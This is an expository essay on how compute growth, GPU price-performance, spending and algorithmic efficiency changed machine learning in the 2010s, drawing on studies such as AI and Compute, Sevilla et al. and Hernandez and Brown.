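# Do hardware and algorithmic improvements of two to four orders of magnitude change what machine learning can do? Evidence from the 2010s

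## The question and the quantities it turns on

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its results improved a great deal during the 2010s. Over the same period, chips did more computation per dollar, researchers found methods that reach the same result with less computation, and the organizations behind the largest experiments spent far more on each one. How much these changes explain machine learning's new abilities is partly a historical question, but it also matters to funders, who may ask that a proposed chip or training method beat the best existing one by a factor of a hundred, or even ten thousand. Whether that request is sensible depends on how long past gains of that size took and what they made possible.

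An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders are a factor of 100 and four are a factor of 10,000.

### Training, chips and scores

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic arranged in layers. The network takes in numbers that represent an image or a passage of text, each layer combines them and passes on the result, and the last layer produces an answer. Every connection between layers has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter, and training sets these strengths. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over millions of examples or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the early layers of an image network may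 come to detect edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones faces or objects, though nobody programs them to.

Most of this work consists of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. The graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images on a screen, is such a chip. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported training AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters, in five to six days on two GPUs. They wrote that networks of this type had until then required too much computation to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images, and that their experiments suggested they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

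AlexNet's task came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. An annual contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. A picture with the official label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so the organizers let each program name five objects and counted a hit if the official label was among them (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The top-5 error rate is the share of test images for which none of the five matches the official label. The winning rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% with AlexNet in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's rate at about 5%.

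Language models are measured differently, by their loss. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average, over a long text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The usual unit is the nat per token, as in *The Race to Efficiency* (2025). A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats about 14%. Loss on ordinary text cannot fall to zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable.

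A benchmark, such as ImageNet, is a fixed test set with a score that lets researchers compare systems. Equal gains in score can represent unequal progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five percentage points. The first leaves about one five-hundredth of the errors, while the second removes fewer than half of them. A score also differs from an ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use "performance" for quantitative measures such as loss and "capabilities" for the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation, whereas a capability may appear abruptly.

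### Counting computation

Computation is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure an amount of computation and are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the rate that chip makers advertise. A machine that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second for a day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which researchers call a petaflop/s-day.

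Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training one model. For many networks a short formula comes close, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, uses it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of data points. The six arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when an example passes through the network and in roughly four more when the computer works out the corrections. A language model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

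A chip can do arithmetic much faster on shorter, less precise numbers. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting all operations alike, whatever their precision. Under that convention, switching to shorter numbers counts as an improvement in the chip and leaves the operation count unchanged. Pilz and colleagues credit such number formats and similar specialization with up to an extra factor of ten.

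### Cheaper chips, better methods, more money

Pilz and colleagues set out the path from a budget to a result as a chain of two conversions:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The hardware determines how many operations an investment of i dollars buys (fₕ), and the training method determines the performance p that those operations produce (fₐ). Performance can therefore improve through better hardware, a better training method, or more spending.

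Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second a chip delivers per dollar of its price. For the chips used in machine learning, it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a method needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. By 2019, for example, networks could match AlexNet with 44 times fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more recent example from frontier models, estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released roughly a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, notes that cleaner or better-chosen training data also reduces the compute a model needs. Most estimates include that saving, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

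Spending is the remaining source, and it requires no technical advance. A laboratory with ten times the budget gets ten times the operations from the same type of chip, provided it can make the chips work together.

Published figures often combine the three. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least two hundredfold. If chips double in price-performance every two years, they account for a factor of four over that period. Better methods need not explain all of the remaining factor of at least fifty, since engineers also learned to keep chips busier and cloud companies cut their prices. Sellers' margins also affect prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studies the falling price of using language models in 2024 and 2025. To isolate the part due to methods, it had to consider only freely downloadable models, where competition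 leaves little margin, and then divide out the trend in chip prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year, so it combines the effects of chips, methods and money in one measure. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, each operation counts as two of the old ones. The compute-equivalent gain of a single innovation is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to get the same result without it.

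Gains in spending, hardware and algorithms multiply because each one scales the result of the others. If a laboratory spends ten times as much, on chips that give four times as many operations per dollar, with a method that gets 25 times as much from each operation, its effective compute rises by a factor of 10 × 4 × 25 = 1,000. In orders of magnitude the gains add, so 1 + 0.6 + 1.4 = 3, which shows how much each source contributed. Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The result was 7.5 million, or 6.9 orders of magnitude, and they described it as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

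Multiplying the gains from each source assumes that the sources are independent, which they sometimes are not. A method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of five in a small training run and fifty in a large one. Part of the larger gain then depends on someone paying for the bigger run, so it can't be attributed clearly to either better methods or more spending.

### From doubling times to factors of ten

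Studies of growth usually report a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double or a cost takes to halve. Ten is 2 multiplied by itself 3.32 times, so

years per factor of ten = 3.32 × doubling time in years

A tenfold improvement takes about 3.32 doublings, so price-performance that doubles every two years improves tenfold in about 6.6 years. By comparison, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the training compute of milestone systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months.

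| Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to 10× | Years to 100× | Years to 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0× | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 years | 1.4× | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

Small differences between estimates of a rate become large over several orders of magnitude. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in chip price-performance at about 1.3-fold a year, close to the 1.4-fold in the bottom row. At 1.3-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes 17 to 18 years instead of 13.

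### What "a thousand times better" can mean

The state of the art is the best result published on a task by a given date. A demand to beat it a thousandfold could refer to the cost of a result, the training compute, the error rate or the training data, and whether the demand is realistic depends on which of these is meant.

Under the cost interpretation, the newcomer must achieve the same result for a thousandth of the money. The $1,000 image classifier would have to cost $1, and by 2021 its cost had fallen to $5.

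A laboratory with enough money can increase training compute a thousandfold without any discovery. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days, so a thousandfold increase would have meant using 2,000 GPUs for the same time, or the original two for about fifteen years. Researchers also study how much better the resulting model performs, using scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its compute, size or data.

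Requiring a thousandth of the error rate is far more demanding. AlexNet missed on 16.4% of its test images, and a thousandth of that rate would be about 25 misses in the contest's 150,000 images. The winning error rate fell about 12.5-fold from 2010 to 2017, little more than one order of magnitude. Some tasks have no room for a thousandfold gain because programs already do them almost perfectly. Pilz and colleagues note that programs that read handwritten digits have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. If "error" means a language model's loss, a thousandfold reduction is impossible because text is partly unpredictable.

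A thousandth of the training data would leave AlexNet with 1,200 photographs, barely more than one for each category it had to recognize.

A laboratory can use a gain in efficiency to get the same result for less money, or it can keep its budget constant and train a better model. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. A thousandfold reduction in cost therefore does not imply a model that is a thousand times better in any other respect.

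### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- Records of inputs count the chips, dollars and operations behind known systems, but the choice of systems sways the answer: Sevilla and colleagues list earlier estimates of the doubling time of training compute that run from 3.4 months (for 2012 to 2018) to over two years (for 2018 to 2020).
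- Repeated experiments reach an old result with newer methods and measure the saving, which depends on the result chosen; Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a bar as low as AlexNet's accuracy tends to understate progress.
- Statistical decompositions fit an equation to many published systems in order to separate compute from methods, and they inherit its assumptions, such as the one Epoch AI concedes is false, that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.
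- Scaling curves come from training a series of ever larger models, and they predict loss better than they predict usefulness.
- Case histories follow a single task from failure to success, but nobody can rerun the decade with computing power held at its 2010 level.
- Forecasts checked against outcomes guard against hindsight, though a good forecast of inputs or scores may say little about abilities: Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still cannot reliably predict when a specific capability will emerge.

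## How much computing power, chip prices and budgets changed from 2010 to 2020

The largest training runs of 2020 used several million times as many operations as the largest of 2010, an increase of six to seven orders of magnitude. Cheaper computation accounts for a little over one of those orders of magnitude. Nearly all the rest came from organizations spending more to run more chips for longer.

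### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of about fifteen well-known systems in *AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis for OpenAI that later counts built on. They found that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. AlphaGo Zero, from the laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. At that pace, compute doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than tenfold each year.

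Papers often leave out how many operations a training run took, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated it in two ways. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations for one example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the chips' rated speed, the training time and a utilization rate, the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. For GPUs they usually assumed a rate of 33%.

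AlexNet allows both calculations. It trained for about 5.5 days on two GPUs, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations per second, or 0.00158 petaflop/s:

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The direct count starts with 1.2 million images, each passed through the network 90 times. Each pass took about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions, and calculating the corrections tripled the total. That gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, within 10% of the other estimate. The two methods agree less closely elsewhere, giving 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days for one large 2016 experiment.

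Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two to three. Errors of that size matter little to a trend this steep. If their estimates were three times too high for AlexNet and three times too low for AlphaGo Zero, the true growth would be about 2.7 million-fold, with a doubling time of roughly 2.9 months. If the errors were reversed, growth would be about 33,000-fold, with a doubling time of roughly 4.1 months.

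The figure for AlphaGo Zero's training compute is more seriously in doubt, because two estimates differ by a factor of about 250. The original analysis gave 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A more recent list from Epoch AI gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is only about 1,400 times the figure for AlexNet. The estimates may differ because they count different things as training. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of the compute behind AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master went into simulating games to generate data, so a count that excluded those games would be far smaller.

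Even without this system, the same list shows a large increase over the decade. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 660,000 times as much as AlexNet and nearly six million times as much as the largest system listed for 2010, a language model from Johns Hopkins University. On these figures, a 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet did happen, but it took until about 2020.

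### A longer record

Fifteen systems are a small sample from which to estimate a growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems and plotted 121 of them, published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being used in an important product. The selection was subjective for systems from 2020 onward, because they were too new for citation counts to be a good measure of importance.

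Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of given size doubles roughly every two years. The similarity suggests that compute grew mostly because machines got faster, while budgets changed little. A 2019 addendum to OpenAI's analysis reports a similar two-year doubling from 1959 to 2012, although its estimates for those older systems were meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, the six-month doubling after 2010 held roughly for both image systems (6.0 months) and language systems (4.8 months), while the data for game-playing systems were too scattered to show a trend.

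Sevilla and colleagues also proposed, more tentatively, that a separate group of very large projects emerged in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. These systems used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than others of their time, and their compute doubled about every ten months. The group has fewer than twenty members. The researchers first picked them out by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. Other thresholds changed the doubling time only slightly, but the researchers wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between this group and other systems.

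In a summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues say that training compute has grown ten billion-fold since 2010. Doubling every six months for twelve years gives growth of only 2²⁴, or about 17 million-fold. The larger figure seems to compare a small system from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022, so it would include the difference between cheap and expensive projects as well as growth over time.

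### Why the estimates of speed disagree

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the 3.4-month doubling had ended around when OpenAI reported it. GPT-3 needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was more than two and a half years older. Lyzhov counted around ten doublings in the compute used by the largest runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. Continuing the earlier trend would have required an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3, at a likely cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

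Both observations fit the data of Sevilla and colleagues. When they restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaZero (December 2017), they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. The disagreement therefore comes from the choice of years and systems, and hardly at all from how each group counted operations.

| Systems | Doubling time, September 2012 to December 2017 | Doubling time, December 2017 to February 2022 |
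|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months (from September 2015) | 8.7 months |

Their preferred explanation is that a few companies suddenly began to spend far more. A single line through all the systems up to 2017 is steep partly because these expensive projects are at its end. A line that starts from them looks flat because its first points are unusually high. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master have a particularly strong effect. When they are included in the series of record-setting systems, the doubling time after 2015 is about a year. When they are excluded, it is roughly the same as it was from 2010 to 2015.

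Another comparison leaves out the two AlphaGo systems from the start. The largest remaining system before 2018 on Epoch AI's list is GNMT, Google's translation network of September 2016, which used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet used four years earlier, a doubling every 3.5 months. GPT-3, 44 months after GNMT, used 47 times as much again, a doubling every eight months. Comparisons between record-holders depend on which systems hold the record, but this one supports OpenAI's measurement for the years up to 2016 and Lyzhov's objection to extending it further.

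Epoch AI found in 2024 that growth in the training compute of the ten largest models at any time had slowed around 2018 but had not stalled, continuing at a little over fourfold a year. A possible reason for the slowdown, it suggested tentatively, is that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so they could grow quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times as much as GPT-3.

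Estimates for single systems can be off by much more than a factor of three. In the comments under Lyzhov's post, readers disagreed about how much computation was used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation gave 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by assuming that 600 versions of the program each trained for the full 14 days. Lyzhov thought the 14 days covered all the versions together, and got 2 × 10²³ from a later paper. Another reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that carry them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40.

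### How fast computation became cheaper

In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI calculated the price-performance of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 by dividing each one's rated speed on 32-bit numbers by its price. The table compares their results with a doubling every two years, the pace people commonly associate with Moore's law.

| GPUs | Doubling time of speed per dollar | Gain over ten years |
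|---|---|---|
| Two-year doubling, for comparison | 2.0 years | 32× |
| Common in machine learning (26) | 2.07 years | 28× |
| All (470) | 2.46 years | 17× |
| Best value in each month (57) | 2.95 years | 10× |

The chips that machine learning researchers used appear to have kept pace with the two-year rule, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted that this reflects how fast the technology improved. Their sample had only 26 of these chips, so plausible doubling times ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 years, and laboratories may have moved to better GPUs as they grew richer. The two settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years. They also rejected "Huang's law", a claim by the head of the chip maker Nvidia that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or 625-fold in a decade.

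The price of GPU computing power fell at different rates for different types of arithmetic. At the rates reported in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), it would fall tenfold in 17 years for 32-bit numbers and in 10 years for 16-bit numbers. It would take about five years for 16-bit multiplications fused with additions, the operation neural networks need most.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this difference to two changes in Nvidia's datacenter chips. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and, a year later, Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Together they raised 16-bit speed by about an order of magnitude. Across all of the company's datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025, speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67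 years for 32-bit numbers, while launch prices doubled every five years. Speed per dollar of launch price therefore doubled about every 2.0 years for 16-bit work and every 2.5 years for 32-bit work. The two-year rule is about right for training that can use 16-bit numbers, and somewhat optimistic otherwise.

All these figures use rated speeds, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which Nvidia's chips can fetch data from memory doubled only about every 3.4 years. Programs that move a lot of data will have gained less than the price-performance trend suggests.

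### How the growth divides between chips and spending

AlphaGo Zero came just over five years after AlexNet and took about 300,000 times as much computation to train. If price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, a dollar bought about 4.2 times as much computation at the end of that period as at the start, which leaves a factor of about 71,000 that cheaper chips don't explain. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper chips supplied about 0.6 of the 5.5, or a ninth of the total. The share is nearly the same if GNMT is used in place of AlphaGo Zero, since chips then contributed a factor of three out of 14,000 over four years.

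*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reached a similar conclusion soon after OpenAI published its figures. Estimates at the time of how long hardware prices took to fall tenfold ranged from four to twelve years, which implied that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The paper put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and noted that the final run alone would have cost $35 million at the rates Google charged outside customers.

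Researchers could spend more only because they learned to use many chips at once. The usual method gives each chip a different batch of examples and then combines the resulting corrections to the model. More chips mean more examples behind each correction, and beyond a certain point the extra examples improve it very little. According to Amodei and Hernandez, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale ones from 2014 to 2016 used ten to a hundred. Later projects overcame this limit with much bigger batches, faster connections between chips, and tasks that divide into independent parts.

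Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project, could be divided in this way. It trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. OpenAI estimates that it used 800 GPUs for 28 days, and each GPU was rated at 4.2 trillion operations per second. Compared with AlexNet, the project used 400 times as many chips for about five times as long, and each chip was 2.7 times as fast. These factors multiply to about 5,400. Chip speed was the smallest of the three, and part of the increase in speed came from using more expensive chips.

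Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives a broader estimate, covering 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Training compute grew by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.12, which implies that spending grew by nearly 0.6. A direct fit to the estimated costs gave about 0.5, or a tripling every year. On these figures, chips account for roughly a fifth of the growth in compute and spending for the rest. The cost estimates are based on the assumptions that laboratories replace chips after two years and use 35% of their rated speed, so the figure for any one system could be several times too high or too low. The growth rates are more reliable, because they stay the same if every estimate is wrong by the same factor.

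Spending on the very largest systems grew more slowly after 2015, by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. This is largely because the early AlphaGo systems were so expensive that later projects look modest by comparison.

### The figures since 2020

Training compute kept growing after 2020 at close to the pace of the 2010s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it grew fivefold a year for leading language models, or about 10,000-fold in total, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. The 10,000-fold estimate is higher because it follows a trend through the five biggest models at each date, and GPT-3 used far more compute than its rivals in 2020. Companies may also have trained larger models without publishing enough detail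 for an estimate.

Chips have improved a little faster than before. Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar, after inflation, rose by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). It barely rose until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The method also differs from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's, since it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and adjusts for the number of bits used to store each value. One comparison over a longer period supports the faster rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar.

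Data on whole machines are less favourable. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year. This implies that performance per dollar rose only about 26% a year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion.

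Spending therefore remains the main source of growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and compute rises fivefold. On these figures, higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in orders of magnitude, about the same share as in the 2010s. Epoch AI also broke down the growth since 2018 by physical cause. Each year the number of chips in a large training run grew 1.69-fold, its length 1.53-fold and the speed of the chips 1.41-fold. How long budgets can keep rising at this rate directly affects what a funder can expect from the next few orders of magnitude.

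### What the counts leave out

These studies count only the computation used in the final training run. Laboratories usually train a model several times to choose its settings, and papers seldom report that computation, so producing a result takes more than the tables show. The counts also leave out gains in algorithmic efficiency, which raised Hernandez and Brown's estimate of growth from 300,000-fold to 7.5 million-fold.

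Above all, a count of inputs does not measure what a system could do. Amodei and Hernandez listed several influential results that used very little compute. The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days in 2017, about 20,000 times less than their figure for AlphaGo Zero. The system that uses the most compute on a task is also not necessarily the most capable. In Epoch AI's list, the poker program Libratus, which played against one opponent at a time, used 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2017. Pluribus, which played against five, used 6.6 × 10¹⁶ in 2019, about 8,000 times less and under a sixth of what AlexNet had needed. If Lyzhov's figures are right, AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, used nearly the same amount of compute as GPT-3, which wrote text on almost any subject.

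## Repeating old results with newer methods and machines

To measure how much more each operation achieves, researchers train newer systems until they match an old result, then compare how many operations and dollars the old and new systems used. Better methods reduce the number of operations, while a lower dollar cost also reflects cheaper machines.

### AlexNet's accuracy with a 44th of the operations

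Hernandez and Brown applied this test to AlexNet and fifteen later image networks. Each had to reach a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, the score of their own copy of AlexNet. (The original did somewhat better, at 83.0%.) For each network they calculated:

operations = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. They stopped counting at the first epoch in which a network matched AlexNet. AlexNet itself took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, if a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one. EfficientNet-b0, a Google design from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Both networks saw the same number of images per epoch, so that number cancels out:

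(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

The computation needed for AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

A network can save computation by needing fewer epochs or by using less computation per epoch. The table splits the savings between the two for each network that held the efficiency record.

| Network | Year | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Total saving |
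|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet's epochs cost 2.6 times as much as AlexNet's, but it needed only an eleventh as many. ShuffleNet owed more to cheaper epochs.

The newer networks VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 needed more computation than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, and ResNet-50, one of the most widely used designs of the decade, reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 2.2. Getting the 44-fold reduction therefore required picking the best network for this particular target.

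Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to five ideas, mostly on indirect evidence, because they ran few experiments that removed one idea at a time. Batch normalization rescales the numbers passed between layers, which makes training more stable. Residual connections carry a layer's input around it, so that very deep networks can still learn. Sparse designs leave out many of the connections between layers. Automated search tries many designs and keeps the best, and better scaling rules fit the size of a network to its task. The inventors of batch normalization reported a 14-fold gain, GoogLeNet's sparse design brought a 4.3-fold gain, and shrinking ResNet-50 to suit the lower target brought a 2.1-fold gain. Multiplying these three would give a 126-fold gain, but that overstates their combined effect because the savings overlap.

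The measured saving also depends on the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each correction shifts the weights. AlexNet's original schedule cuts the rate tenfold every 30 epochs. With a stepped schedule like this, many newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown kept the original schedule for AlexNet but lowered the rate smoothly for the newer networks, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four.

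The saving also depends on when training stops. AlexNet had reached 78.8% by epoch 62 and gained 0.3 percentage points over the other 28 epochs. If training had stopped at epoch 62, the saving would have been 30-fold. EfficientNet's total is so small that one extra epoch would have lowered the saving from 44-fold to about 36-fold. All these figures are still well above one order of magnitude.

### The same test in translation and games

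Hernandez and Brown also compared published training runs on a few other tasks.

| Old result | Newer system | Task | Saving | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | Image recognition | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | English–French translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | English–French translation | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
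| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | Its own rerun | Dota 2 | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

For the 61-fold figure, they put the training of Seq2Seq, a Google translation network from 2014, at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller version of the Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in all and matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through its training:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

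The accuracy of such a comparison depends on both of its compute estimates. The GNMT row uses an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Google's earlier translation network. Epoch AI's list gives 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would raise the saving from ninefold to more than 400-fold.

The results for Go and Dota 2, a team video game, are even less reliable as measures of the pace of progress. In each case a single laboratory improved its own recent system, which is easier than improving on years of work by a whole field. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, also trained for ten months while the game's publisher kept changing the rules and its own engineers altered the network. The rerun started from scratch with the final network and rules, so part of its fivefold reduction in compute came from not having to adapt to these changes.

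### Learning from fewer attempts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and each step it takes in a game or simulation is a sample. Simulated samples are easy to collect, but a real robot moves slowly and breaks, so samples can be scarcer than computation. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, therefore counted the samples that successive methods needed to reach the same scores, using training curves from published papers.

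On 57 Atari video games, the number of frames needed to match DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015, halved about every 11 months. With stronger programs as the target, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. On simulated robot tasks, the halving time averaged 11 months for programs that received exact positions and speeds, and 5 months for programs that received only images. The results for image-based programs covered a much shorter period.

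The most ambitious Atari projects increased the number of samples they used 450-fold in about five years, from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. At 60 frames a second, that is 39 days of play versus nearly 48 years. Dorner estimated that roughly half the improvement in record scores came from the extra samples, and the rest from better methods and more computation.

Some of the savings in samples required extra computation. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN, more than ten times as sample-efficient in short training runs only by changing its settings so that it updated its network more often for each frame. In one case, this took 32 times as much computation per sample. The savings also have a limit. If the trend for one simulated walking task continued, a program would master the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considers almost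 certainly impossible.

### What the savings were worth in dollars

OpenAI's summary of the AlexNet experiment compares the 44-fold saving in computation with the 11-fold fall in its price that would occur over the same seven years if the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years. Together, these would make reaching AlexNet's accuracy about 480 times cheaper (44 × 11), or 2.7 orders of magnitude, with 1.6 coming from better methods and 1.0 from cheaper chips.

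Less favourable assumptions reduce the total, though not by much in orders of magnitude. If chip price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, the hardware gain is sevenfold. Combined with the 30-fold reduction in operations, that gives a total gain of about 210-fold, or 2.3 orders of magnitude.

The 480-fold figure is a calculation. Prices actually paid come from DAWNBench, a Stanford University competition in which entrants trained a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as quickly or as cheaply as possible. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, and date the cheaper run to September 2017. That date must be wrong, because Stanford DAWN, which ran the contest, dates the $2,323 run to October 2017. Dorner dates the cheaper run to September 2018, which fits the other entries. These include one at $49.30 in April 2018 and a three-hour run for $25 that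 Howard (2018) described the same month in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*.

The starting price is also open to question, because the organizers submitted two runs of their own in October 2017. The one not used as the starting point cost $1,113, and the fall from that price is 88-fold.

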